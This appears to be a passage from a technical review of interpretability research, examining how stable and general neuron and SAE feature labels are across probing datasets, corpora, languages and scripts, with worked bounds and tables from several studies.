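Explanations also vary by chance, because any probing dataset is a sample. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of a TCAV direction falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random images compared with the concept's images. They treat the effect that Ramaswamy and colleagues found as a separate issue.

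Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed a similar theory for neuron labels. They describe labelling as a search for the concept that is most similar to the neuron on the probing dataset:

ĉ = argmax over c in C of ŝim(f, c; D)

Here f is the neuron, C is the list of candidate concepts, D is the probing dataset and ŝim is the similarity measured on D. This could be accuracy, AUROC, IoU or something else. The similarity that matters is the true one, sim(f, c), which one would get from unlimited images of the same kind. If the images in D are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ every concept's measured similarity is within r of its true similarity. For accuracy, the share of images on which the neuron and the concept are both present or both absent, the bound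 is

r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of images. The number of concepts |C| appears because the search has |C| chances to be fooled. Yan and colleagues allow each concept a failure probability of δ/|C|, so the total can't exceed δ.

With 1,000 concepts and 95% confidence, the logarithm is ln(2 × 1,000/0.05) = ln(40,000), or about 10.6. With 1,000 images, r = √(10.6/2,000), or about 0.07. A longer list of concepts would increase r only slightly, to 0.08 for 20,000 candidates.

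For AUROC, the denominator becomes 2ρ(1 − ρ)n, where ρ is the share of images that contain the concept. This makes a large difference for rare concepts.

| Similarity measure | Images | Concept appears in | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1,000 | any share | 0.07 |
| Accuracy | 10,000 | any share | 0.02 |
| AUROC | 10,000 | 1 image in 10 | 0.08 |
| AUROC | 10,000 | 1 image in 100 | 0.23 |
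| AUROC | 10,000 | 1 image in 1,000 | 0.73 |

A bound of 0.73 is nearly useless, because a perfect AUROC is only 0.5 above chance. The 10,000 images contain about ten examples of the concept, and lowering the bound to 0.07 would take about a million images.

The chosen label can be up to 2r worse than the best one, since its score may be r too high while the best concept's score is r too low. For accuracy with 1,000 images, this gap is about 0.15.

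The small errors for accuracy are a little misleading. Suppose a neuron is active on 5% of images and a concept appears in 0.1%. If the neuron is active on every image with the concept, the accuracy is 95.1%, and if it is active on none of them, the accuracy is 94.9%. An error bound of 0.02 is ten times the difference between these two accuracies, which is 0.002. So switching from AUROC to accuracy makes the bound look better without making a rare concept easier to recognize.

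These are worst-case bounds, and typical errors should be smaller. In simulations with 1,000 made-up concepts, Yan and colleagues found that the error shrank at about the predicted rate, in proportion to 1/√n. They also ran CLIP-Dissect on a ResNet-50 with between 100 and 50,000 images. One neuron's label was "python", "sculpture" or "reptiles", depending on the number of images.

### Resampling the images

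A researcher can also estimate the effect of chance with a bootstrap. Yan and colleagues draw a new dataset of the same size from the probing dataset, with replacement, so that some images appear several times and others not at all. They label the neuron again using the new dataset, and repeat this process 100 times. Then they collect labels, starting with the most frequent, until these account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. The result is a set of candidate concepts instead of a single label. The method takes fairly little compute, because the network only has to process each image once. In their test with CLIP-Dissect, 100 resamples added about 30% to the running time.

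They applied this to Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect on three image networks, with Broden as the probing dataset, and reported the number of labels needed to cover 90% of the runs.

| Network | Method | Average share of runs with the top label | Average number of labels covering 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Network Dissection | 79.2% | 2.08 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 3.11 |
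| ViT-B/16 | Network Dissection | 91.3% | 1.34 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP-Dissect | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Network Dissection | 27.8% | 6.99 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | CLIP-Dissect | 53.7% | 5.61 |

Neither method is consistently more stable than the other. On ConvNeXt-Base, the most common Network Dissection label appears in just over a quarter of runs, so labels from a single run would contain a lot of noise.

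For ResNet-50, the top label appeared in 79.2% of runs on average, so two runs using images from the same source could disagree up to 37% of the time. Some of the 49% to 56% disagreement between ADE20K and Pascal may therefore be noise. Noise is unlikely to explain most of it, because resampling will often just swap one near-synonym for another, and all 123 neurons had passed the cutoff on both datasets.

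Yan and colleagues prove a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right concept. The proof assumes that the right concept is on the list and that its true similarity exceeds every other concept's by a fixed margin. It also treats the runs as independent, although every resample comes from the same original images and shares whatever is unusual about them. The guarantee is therefore probably somewhat optimistic.

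### Two stable answers that disagree

Yan and colleagues present the bootstrap as a test of whether a label is consistent "across different probing datasets", but those datasets are all resamples of one dataset. Both the bootstrap and the bound assume that the images come from a single distribution. They measure how much the label might change with another sample from that distribution, but not with images from a different distribution.

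Suppose a neuron is active on every image of a pool table or a horse and on nothing else. In one collection, 5% of images show pool tables and 1% show horses, so the IoU is 5/6 for "pool table" and 1/6 for "horse". In a second collection, the percentages are reversed. With 10,000 images from each, the bootstrap would almost always return "pool table" on the first collection and "horse" on the second. More images would only make each answer look more certain. If the collections were merged, the answer would depend on how many images each one contributed, so it wouldn't be neutral either.

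Similarly, a bootstrap of the Quora questions could at best confirm that the song label for BERT's neuron 221 is stable on Quora. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) checks the two issues separately for sets of neurons that supposedly share a function. One check looks for an average Jaccard overlap below 0.7 between the sets found in resamples of the same data, and another looks for an overlap near zero between the sets found in different datasets.

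Yan and colleagues open their paper with a neuron in a chest X-ray model that responds to a hospital's markings on the image, though it supposedly represents lung opacity. If the probing images all come from that hospital, and the markings mostly appear on scans with lung opacity, the label "lung opacity" will have a high true similarity to the neuron and stay stable across bootstrap resamples. The label would fail only on scans from another hospital.

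## Explanations of single neurons in generative language models

Labels for neurons in GPT-style language models, which generate text by predicting the next token, can fail in much the same way as the lung-opacity label, by fitting little beyond the data used to write them. Researchers usually study the neurons in these models' MLP blocks. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether high-scoring explanations of such neurons hold on new sentences, and many did not.

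### GPT-4's explanations for GPT-2 XL

In the 2023 OpenAI project *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of about 300,000 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 based each explanation on passages that strongly activated the neuron.

GPT-4 uses an explanation to predict a neuron's activations on five strongly activating and five random passages from GPT-2 XL's training corpus. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Only about 1,700 explanations, or 0.6%, scored at least 0.8.

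### New sentences for 300 neurons

Huang and colleagues picked 300 of those 1,700 neurons at random. They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the explanation describes and on nothing else, and tested the two parts of that claim separately.

For the first half, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence around each one. For the second half, the researchers searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each string fit the explanation. The neuron counted as active whenever its activation was above zero. The researchers checked the test sentences by hand, found that more than 95% were valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

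Precision here is the share of fitting strings on which the neuron is active, and it averaged 0.64. Recall is the share of activating strings that fit the explanation, and it averaged 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two as a harmonic mean, averaged 0.56. When Huang and colleagues paired explanations with random neurons, F1 was 0.00, so the explanations do contain real information. But the neurons were inactive on more than a third of the strings that they should have responded to. (The recall figure depends on how many sentences of each kind are in the test, so it doesn't mean that half of a neuron's activations in ordinary text fit its explanation.)

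The original scores did not distinguish the better explanations from the worse ones. Their correlation with F1 was −0.1, but all 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1, a range so narrow that a relationship would be hard to detect.

Huang and colleagues also tested groups of neurons with similar explanations. They trained a linear classifier to predict from the whole group's activations whether a string fit the explanation, and did the same for groups of random neurons.

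| Neurons in the group | F1, random neurons | F1, neurons with similar explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Choosing 16 neurons by their explanations works only slightly better than choosing 16 at random. As with the random directions in BERT, a good result for a group of labelled neurons means little until someone has run the same test on unlabelled neurons.

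### Why a high score did not carry over

Huang and colleagues give an example of how a bad explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and GPT-4 explains it as "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake can lower the score only if "2001" appears in one of the ten passages. If a share p of the passages in the corpus contain "2001", the probability that at least one of the five random passages does is

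1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If p is 1 in 1,000, this is about 0.5%. The five top passages might also mention 2001, since years tend to appear together, but the mistake will usually go unnoticed. Adding more random text is inefficient, because it would take about 3,000 passages to have a 95% chance of including a "2001". Testing the explanation on sentences written to fit it reveals the mistake immediately, because about half of them contain "2001" and precision falls to 0.5.

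Correlation can also be high when an explanation makes the opposite mistake and leaves out things that activate the neuron. Suppose that among 100 tokens, a neuron has an activation of 10 on five tokens that name days of the week, 1 on ten unrelated words, and 0 on everything else. Someone who believes the explanation "days of the week" guesses 10 for the five days and 0 for the rest. The correlation between these guesses and the actual activations is 0.99, but recall is only 0.33, because just five of the 15 tokens that activate the neuron are days.

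It may be reasonable to disregard weak activations by raising the threshold above zero, and doing so could improve the explanations' recall. It can't improve their precision, because a higher threshold can't increase the number of strings that fit an explanation and count as active.

One of the 300 neurons had the explanation "days of the week". It was active on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in a sentence that began "Thursday is usually reserved for". It was also consistently active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and the days that did not activate it had no "on" before them. The neuron seems to respond to certain words after "on", and days of the week are probably the most common of these in ordinary text. The two explanations would rarely make different predictions on web text, because people so often write "on Wednesday". If the corpus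 had consisted of posts about social media, GPT-4 might have given an explanation about internet platforms.

Another explanation was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". When Huang and colleagues replaced the adjectives in the test sentences with their opposites, such as "major" for "minor", the neuron activated about as strongly. In a sample of 100 explanations that had missed some of a neuron's activations, they found at least six cases involving opposites. Most of the missed activations were unrelated to the explanation, but they often shared a different coherent concept. One would expect this if the neurons were polysemantic and each explanation covered only one of a neuron's meanings.

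Vague wording may cause some of the errors. More than 30% of the GPT-4 explanations contain "related to", and it's hard to say which foods fit the explanation "mentions of pizza and related food items". Explanations about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. GPT-3.5's test sentences are also a rather narrow kind of text, so the precision of 0.64 may not hold for other text, such as novels or code.

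### Swapping activations between prompts

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these neurons as the explanations imply. For example, if the model correctly continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024, the researchers run the prompt again but replace a neuron's activation with its value from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001.

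They did this for six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, which together cover 27% of the explanations. Each concept had two tasks, such as converting miles to kilometers or naming a country's capital, with 256 pairs of prompts per task. They swapped groups of neurons of various sizes, chosen by explanation score, at random, or by how closely the neurons' activations tracked the concept in the test inputs.

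On most tasks, the neurons with the best explanations had about as much effect as random ones. Explanations about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by their activations had a far larger effect, and in the first layer the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of it. Huang and colleagues found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the model's behavior.

This is a serious problem for anyone using the explanations to choose which neurons to edit. It is weaker evidence that the explanations are false, because a neuron can respond reliably to numbers and still contribute little to a particular task. The activation-based ranking also had the advantage of being calculated from the test inputs themselves.

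### Neurons that predict a particular word

A label doesn't have to come from top-activating examples. Each MLP neuron has a fixed vector of output weights, w. The model multiplies w by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that later layers read. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* uses w to find neurons that promote one particular next token:

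s = max over tokens t of ⟨w, eₜ⟩

Here eₜ is the vector that represents token t in the model's vocabulary. If s is high, the best-matching token is typically the model's top prediction when the neuron is highly active. The calculation doesn't use a labelling corpus, so a label such as "predicts 'go'" can't depend on the choice of corpus.

The study took the 40 highest-scoring neurons in each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large and ran 10,000 prompts from the Pile to find the 20 that activated each neuron most. For 50 pairs of a neuron and an attention head (a part of the model that moves information between tokens), it reports how many of the Pile's component datasets appear in the top prompts. The number was three to five for most pairs and nine for one. A neuron that promotes "go" in code, news and academic papers is much more likely to have a stable meaning than BERT's neuron 221.

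The contexts that activate these neurons still vary. One neuron in GPT-2 Large promotes the word "number". One attention head activates it in phrases about rankings, such as "peaked at number one", and another activates it in phrases such as "mobile number" and "passport number". Its top examples would probably be about chart positions in a corpus of music journalism and about identification in a corpus of official forms. An explanation based on either corpus would be right about when the neuron is active there, although the neuron promotes the same word in both.

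Explanations of these contexts didn't generalize very well. GPT-4 explained when each head activates its neuron, then used those explanations to classify new prompts from a separate part of the Pile. The average score for GPT-2 Large was about 0.575, where 0.5 is chance. So the label from the weights held up best, but it covers only neurons closely tied to a single word.

### The 2026 case for neurons

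Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, list the BERT result among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at the outputs of neurons more generally and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" whether the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. If someone labelled this neuron using security forums and then using religious texts, the two labels would look unrelated. An existing automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

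The words "at once" matter because a neuron could contribute one concept in one kind of text and an unrelated concept in another, while still contributing only one at a time.

The easiest way for this to happen involves the sign of the activation. In many recent models, including Llama and Qwen, the activation h of an MLP neuron is a product of two terms:

h = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

The vector x is the input to the MLP block, and g and u are weight vectors. The first term acts as a gate because SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The second term can have either sign, so when the gate is open, h can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The model adds a multiple of w to the residual stream when h is positive and a multiple of −w when h is negative, which may have a completely different effect. The John neuron's gate is open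 only when its activation is negative, so ranking text by highest activation would miss the examples where the gate is open.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata counts each neuron's two signs, or "poles", separately. Cammarata started the 2023 OpenAI project, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

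This figure is for individual poles, and the figure for whole neurons is lower. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main function at each pole, and the two functions might be unrelated.

Cammarata acknowledges how much the 90% figure depends on definitions. A neuron for the Titanic activates strongly on text about the ship, but its weaker activations include text about other voyages and steam engines. Whether these count as the same function is partly a matter of taste, as is whether an idiom and its equivalent in another language are one thing or two. The increase from 1.7% to 90% therefore reflects a change in what counts as interpretable, as well as newer models and better tools.

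### Do the new descriptions hold on other text?

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has more direct tests. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. When the inactive passages were random text, a second model given a description predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage.

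This test is fairly easy because most random passages are nothing like the description. Suppose the 95% applies equally to active and inactive passages, and the neuron is active in one passage in 100. Out of 10,000 passages, the second model would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only 16% of the flagged passages would activate the neuron. A description can score well on this test and still be too broad, which was a large part of the problem with the GPT-2 XL explanations.

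The agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something beyond the passages in the corpus. It doesn't show that the descriptions have high precision, because an agent needs only one successful text, and the neuron might not activate on many others that fit the description equally well.

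Tigges and colleagues also found support for ignoring weak activations. Most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, and setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. If the same were true of GPT-2 XL, many of the activations that its neurons' explanations missed would have little effect on its predictions.

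But smaller models seem to rely on a larger share of their neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured the share of neurons that 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it was 37.9% for the smallest model (270 million parameters) and 21.5% for the largest (27 billion). GPT-2 XL is closer in size to the smallest model, so there is less reason to dismiss its weaker activations.

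The same post describes a complication similar to the corpus problem. Neurons inside an expert process only the tokens that the router sends them, so the router has already sorted the text before anyone looks for top examples. When inneratom-ai looked only at the routed tokens in two mixture-of-experts models, a neuron's strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens. The neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm, rather than the router, sorted the same tokens, so some of their apparent simplicity came from the sorting. This may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where routing depends much less on the token's identity, and inneratom-ai had not yet checked that model.

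Some neurons are at least useful on text that wasn't used to label them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons based on their top-activating passages, descriptions and outputs, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This would be unlikely if the neurons' labels described only the corpus they came from. However, these few neurons were picked for the task, so their success is weak evidence about the typical neuron.

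### What this changes about the BERT result

The 2026 studies make it less likely that the BERT percentages apply to MLP neurons in current models, but they don't show that neuron 221 had a single meaning. Neuron 221 is a coordinate of a layer's output, to which many MLP neurons and attention heads contribute, so it has no output vector of its own that could reveal a common role. Treating its positive and negative activations separately wouldn't yield a single meaning either, because the songs and the dated events both came from the positive end.

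Cammarata argues that most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons that begin with one function and develop related ones. If so, we would expect labels to change between corpora. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Its examples from home-improvement articles would mostly show the last two, while those from a list of surnames would show only the first. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, which could easily dominate its top examples in a collection of storm reports. A neuron can therefore have one main function across a large mixed corpus and still get a different label from a specialized corpus.

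The share of poles with one main job therefore can't be used to decide whether a label will transfer. Repeating the BERT comparison on MLP neurons would answer this more directly. Researchers would label the same poles separately from code, fiction, encyclopedia articles and chat, then check each label on the other three, with random directions as a control. The labelling study that inneratom-ai announced on November 28, 2026, to test the 90% figure would be more informative if it kept its sources of text separate.

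## Feature labels tested across languages and scripts

Code, fiction and chat differ in subject as well as style, so a label written from one may fail on another because the subject changed. Translation allows a fairer test because it changes the language but keeps the content the same. Karne (2026) tested labels for SAE features this way in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*. Many features with labels such as "political leaders" were active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence but not on a Serbian version.

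### One language in two alphabets

Translated words rarely match the originals exactly in meaning, and a translator may reorganize the sentence. Serbian allows a stricter comparison because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and a fixed table converts one into the other. The capital, for example, is Београд in Cyrillic and Beograd in Latin. The two versions of a sentence have the same words in the same order, but a language model receives quite different tokens for them. If a feature is active on one version and inactive on the other, a difference in meaning can't be the reason.

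Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations of news, children's books and travel guides. Each sentence appeared in English, Russian and Serbian Cyrillic, and a program converted the Cyrillic Serbian into Latin script. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased the English sentences and translated the paraphrases into Russian and Serbian. Native speakers accepted 96% of the English paraphrases, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian, and corrected the rest. Karne also paired each sentence with a random, unrelated one of similar length in the same language and script. The three conditions (original, paraphrase and random sentence) each had 300 sentences in four versions, for a total of 3,600 texts.

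Karne studied Gemma-3-27B using Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with 16,384 features per layer and an L0 between 10 and 20. For each text, Karne recorded which features were active on the last token. The labels came from Neuronpedia. Karne mainly used labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the analysis with labels by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

### What the versions have in common

Before looking at labels, Karne compared the whole sets of active features. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap across all layers.

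| What differs | Texts compared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 |
| Wording | English original and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | 0.50 |
| Script, wording and language | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and meaning | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

Each text had about 22 active features at layer 31. At that size, an overlap of 0.13 means that two texts share about 5 features, 0.39 about 12, and 0.73 about 19. Changing the alphabet of a whole sentence therefore replaces fewer features than rewording it in English.

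An earlier, smaller study, Karne's *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), also found more overlap between scripts than between paraphrases, averaging 0.58 and 0.54 across 30 sentences and five Gemma 3 models. The overlap between scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest. In Llama-3.1-8B, which Karne added in the later study with a different set of SAEs, it was 0.48, so the figures depend a good deal on the model and the SAEs.

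Using the last token probably affects these figures too. Most of the sentences presumably end with a full stop, which is the same token in every version, so some of the shared features could be for punctuation or the end of a sentence. Because unrelated sentences would also share those features, the gap between 0.39 and 0.13 is better evidence of shared meaning than the 0.39 alone.

### The miss rate

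Two texts can share a dozen features even if many individual features respond unreliably. To test individual features, Karne built a pool of feature–sentence pairs for each of four layers. A pair entered the pool only if the feature was active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of the sentence, and a language model judged that the feature's label described content rather than spelling, script or a particular language. The second condition removed a third of the labels.

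For a version c of the sentences, such as Serbian Latin, the miss rate is

MR(c) = (1/|P|) × Σ 1[feature i is inactive on version c of sentence s]

Here P is the pool, |P| is the number of pairs in it, and the sum runs over all pairs (i, s). The bracket equals 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise.

Feature 4430 at layer 40, for example, has the label "mice". One of the sentences quotes a researcher on four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic. The feature was active on the English and Russian versions, so this feature-sentence pair is in the pool. It was also active on the Serbian Latin version but inactive on the Cyrillic version, so the pair counts as a miss only for Cyrillic. If the feature were in the pool with three more sentences and active on both Serbian versions of each, its miss rate would be 0% for Latin and 25% for Cyrillic. The published rate for layer 40 combines 2,143 such pairs.

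| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic rate / Latin rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the miss rate averages 30.1% for the two Serbian versions, about four times the rate for English paraphrases. Of the 1,392 pairs for this layer, about 480 were misses in Cyrillic and 360 in Latin. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the Cyrillic miss rate to the Latin one is 1.23 to 1.48. Karne calculated it by resampling whole features, since one feature can appear in many pairs. The difference between the scripts at layer 16 could easily be due to chance.

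Gemini's labels gave nearly the same ratio at layer 53, and two smaller Gemma 3 models showed the same pattern. In the 1B model, the average Serbian miss rate reached 53.8% in the last layer tested. Karne did not repeat this part of the study on another model family.

The features are still useful in Serbian. At layer 53, they were active on 65% of the Cyrillic sentences in the pool but on only about 4% of unrelated Cyrillic sentences. A monitoring system based on such a feature would miss about a third of the relevant text in Serbian Cyrillic.

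### Why English and Russian had an advantage

The way Karne chose the pairs makes the gap between Serbian and the other languages look larger than it is. Suppose a feature responds to half of the relevant sentences in each language, independently of the other languages, and always treats a paraphrase like the original. If we keep only the sentences where it was active in both English and Russian, its miss rate will be 0% for English paraphrases and Russian originals but 50% for Serbian, even though the feature works equally well in all three languages.

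Real features are surely less extreme, but the same bias applies. Karne acknowledges this and calls the size of the gap between languages an upper bound. The fourfold figure also depends on comparing Serbian with English. The Serbian rate at layer 53 is only about twice the Russian rate, although Russian had the same kind of advantage as English.

One could measure the bias by choosing pairs active in English and Serbian and testing them on Russian. If the miss rate for Russian rose to about 30%, there would be little reason to think the features handle Serbian worse.

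This bias doesn't affect the comparison between the two alphabets, because Karne used neither Serbian version to choose the pairs. That makes the result much more convincing, though it is smaller. The Cyrillic rate was also 14% to 23% higher in every group of topics, so foreign names in news stories are unlikely to explain the difference.

Karne's explanation is that models are trained on less Serbian Cyrillic. English makes up 40% to 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large web archive, compared with 6% to 7% for Russian and less than 0.3% for Serbian. A 2016 estimate puts the split between Latin and Cyrillic in Serbian at about 70 to 30, though Karne had earlier described the two scripts as about equally common. The miss rates follow the same order, from English to Russian to Serbian Latin to Serbian Cyrillic. However, the selection of pairs would put English and Russian first in any case,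 so most of the support for this explanation comes from the difference between the two Serbian scripts. The shares also describe the web, and Gemma's training data may have a different mix of languages.

The gap could come from the SAE instead of the model. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that SAEs trained only on English represent connections between languages weakly and may lose features for rarer languages altogether. McDougall and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs on text similar to the model's own, so they are not English-only, but Serbian Cyrillic was probably rare in both sets of text. Training a second SAE for the same model on much more Serbian text would show how much of the gap comes from the SAE.

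### A wrong label or a missing limit

A miss may mean that the label is wrong, or that it names the right concept but needs a limit, such as "in English and Russian".

Karne checked 60 misses by hand. In 92% of them, the label at least partly described the feature's top examples, but the concept in the label was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. One feature at layer 31, labeled "emergency preparedness", was active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' unclear demands, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. The label doesn't explain the feature's activity even in English, so the miss in Serbian is hardly a failure to detect emergency preparedness.

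The "mice" feature is a better example of a label that leaves out a limit on when the feature is active, because the sentence is about mice. A layer 53 feature labeled "Muslim" is another. It was active on three versions of a sentence about Muhammad but not on the Cyrillic one. Neither label gives a reader reason to expect the alphabet to matter.

This check was small, and Karne did it alone, knowing which script each feature had missed. It also covered only the misses. If many of the sentences that did activate the features lacked the labelled concept, the labels are worse in general than the miss rate suggests.

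The miss rate provides little information about the wording of labels. Karne used the labels only to remove features that did not seem to be about content, so replacing every content label with a different content label would not change the result. At layer 53, the miss rate for Serbian Latin is 24.3% with all features and 25.6% with content features alone. Karne reasonably presents this as evidence that the filter did not create the result, but it also means that the miss rate mainly measures whether a feature behaves consistently across versions of a sentence.

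One could test a label directly by writing sentences that fit it, as Huang and colleagues did for GPT-2 XL, and then translating them. If a feature labeled "mice" were inactive on many of the English sentences, the label would be wrong or too broad. If the feature were active on the English sentences but inactive on their Serbian translations, the label would need to be narrowed to exclude such text.

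### What an inactive feature means

Reading only the last token creates a further problem. A feature for mice is probably most active on the word for mice and may no longer be active at the end of the sentence. The average sentence has 26 tokens in English, 40 in Serbian Latin and 45 in Serbian Cyrillic, so the relevant word tends to be further from the end in Cyrillic. If the feature's activation fades after the word, it would therefore go undetected in more Cyrillic sentences, even if it responded equally well to the word in all three versions.

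Karne found that the number of tokens explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the two scripts. This check compared whole sets of active features, though, and the miss rate could be more sensitive to token count. Checking whether each feature is active anywhere in the sentence would help. But when Karne compared the sets using the maximum over all tokens, the overlaps were close to 1 and no longer separated related sentences from unrelated ones. This should be less of a problem for a single feature with a specific label.

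Some of the inactive features may also have been close to activating. These SAEs set a feature to zero when its value is below a threshold learned separately for each feature. At layer 31, the median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, and about 12% were within 10% of theirs, so a modest reduction would turn some active features off.

Reductions of this kind seem to be common. Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025), in *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, took English phrases that strongly activated features in Gemma 2 2B and machine-translated them into nine languages. Average activations were up to 26% lower for the five languages with less training data, such as Hindi and Malayalam, than for the high-resource group, which included Russian and Chinese. If Serbian reduced activations by 26% in Karne's study, a feature at 1.67 times its threshold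 would fall to 1.24 times and remain active. One at 1.2 times would fall to 0.89 times and count as a miss, although its response was only a quarter weaker. (The translations into Hindi and Malayalam may also have been worse, as Sin and colleagues acknowledge, and a bad translation could lower the activation by itself.)

Karne suggests that when the model is less certain, a more general feature might be active in place of the missing one, for example a feature for athletes instead of one for Olympic athletes. The model would then still represent most of the content, but an auditor who watches only the feature for Olympic athletes would miss the sentence.

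It is also unclear how much the model relies on the features in the pool. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) looked for features that recur when Gemma models translate between different pairs of languages, with instructions in different languages. Twenty-two features recurred in all four settings, but only one had the expected effect on translation both when amplified and when removed. Karne similarly required features to be active in both English and Russian, so some of the selected features may have little effect on the model's output, and their absence in Serbian may matter equally little.

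Some features have the same role in several languages. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) selected one feature per model using English sentences and used its direction to add or remove negation in four languages. This worked at least 91% of the time in every language for Gemma-3-4B and at least 93% for Qwen3.5-9B, though Llama-3.1-8B did worse in Vietnamese. The method may work so well across languages because negation is much more common than mice or Olympic athletes. Layer depth may also matter, since the Gemma feature comes from layer 4 and Karne found the smallest gap between English and Serbian in the earliest layer tested.

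The Gemma feature is active on words that mark negation, such as "not", while the Llama feature is active on other words in a negated context. Both could get the short label "negation", which would leave out this difference.

### Units associated with one language

Karne studied features that seem to represent content. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied language-associated units, which are active mostly on text in one language or a few. They found that most of these units were different when the script changed.

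They identified the units with a measure that Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each language k, let aₖ be the share of tokens on which the unit is active. Dividing by the total over all languages gives pₖ = aₖ / Σⱼ aⱼ, and the entropy is

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

A low H means the unit's activity is concentrated in a few languages. Suppose a unit is active on 18% of Hindi tokens and on 1% of tokens in each of two other languages. Then the pₖ are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, so H is about 0.39. If the unit were equally active in all three languages, H would be ln 3, or about 1.10.

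Verma and colleagues applied this to MLP neurons and SAE features in Llama and Gemma models, using FLORES+ sentences in eleven languages, including Hindi, Chinese and Russian but not Serbian. They converted the non-Latin text to Latin letters with standard software and identified the units again from scratch.

The Jaccard overlap between the units for native and romanized text was mostly below 0.3 for both neurons and SAE features, and averaged about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B. The units for romanized text hardly overlapped with those for English either, so the model was not simply processing romanized Hindi as English. Scrambling word order had much less effect, with overlaps of around 0.6 in the larger models.

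Poor understanding of romanized text only partly explains the change of units. Verma and colleagues had the models translate both forms into English and scored the output by its similarity to reference translations. Llama-3-8B scored 0.75 for native Russian and 0.67 for romanized Russian, so it understood both fairly well. For Chinese, the scores were 0.69 and 0.29. The change of units is therefore better evidence about the effect of script in Russian than in Chinese, where the model seems to have lost much of the meaning.

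### How the two results fit together

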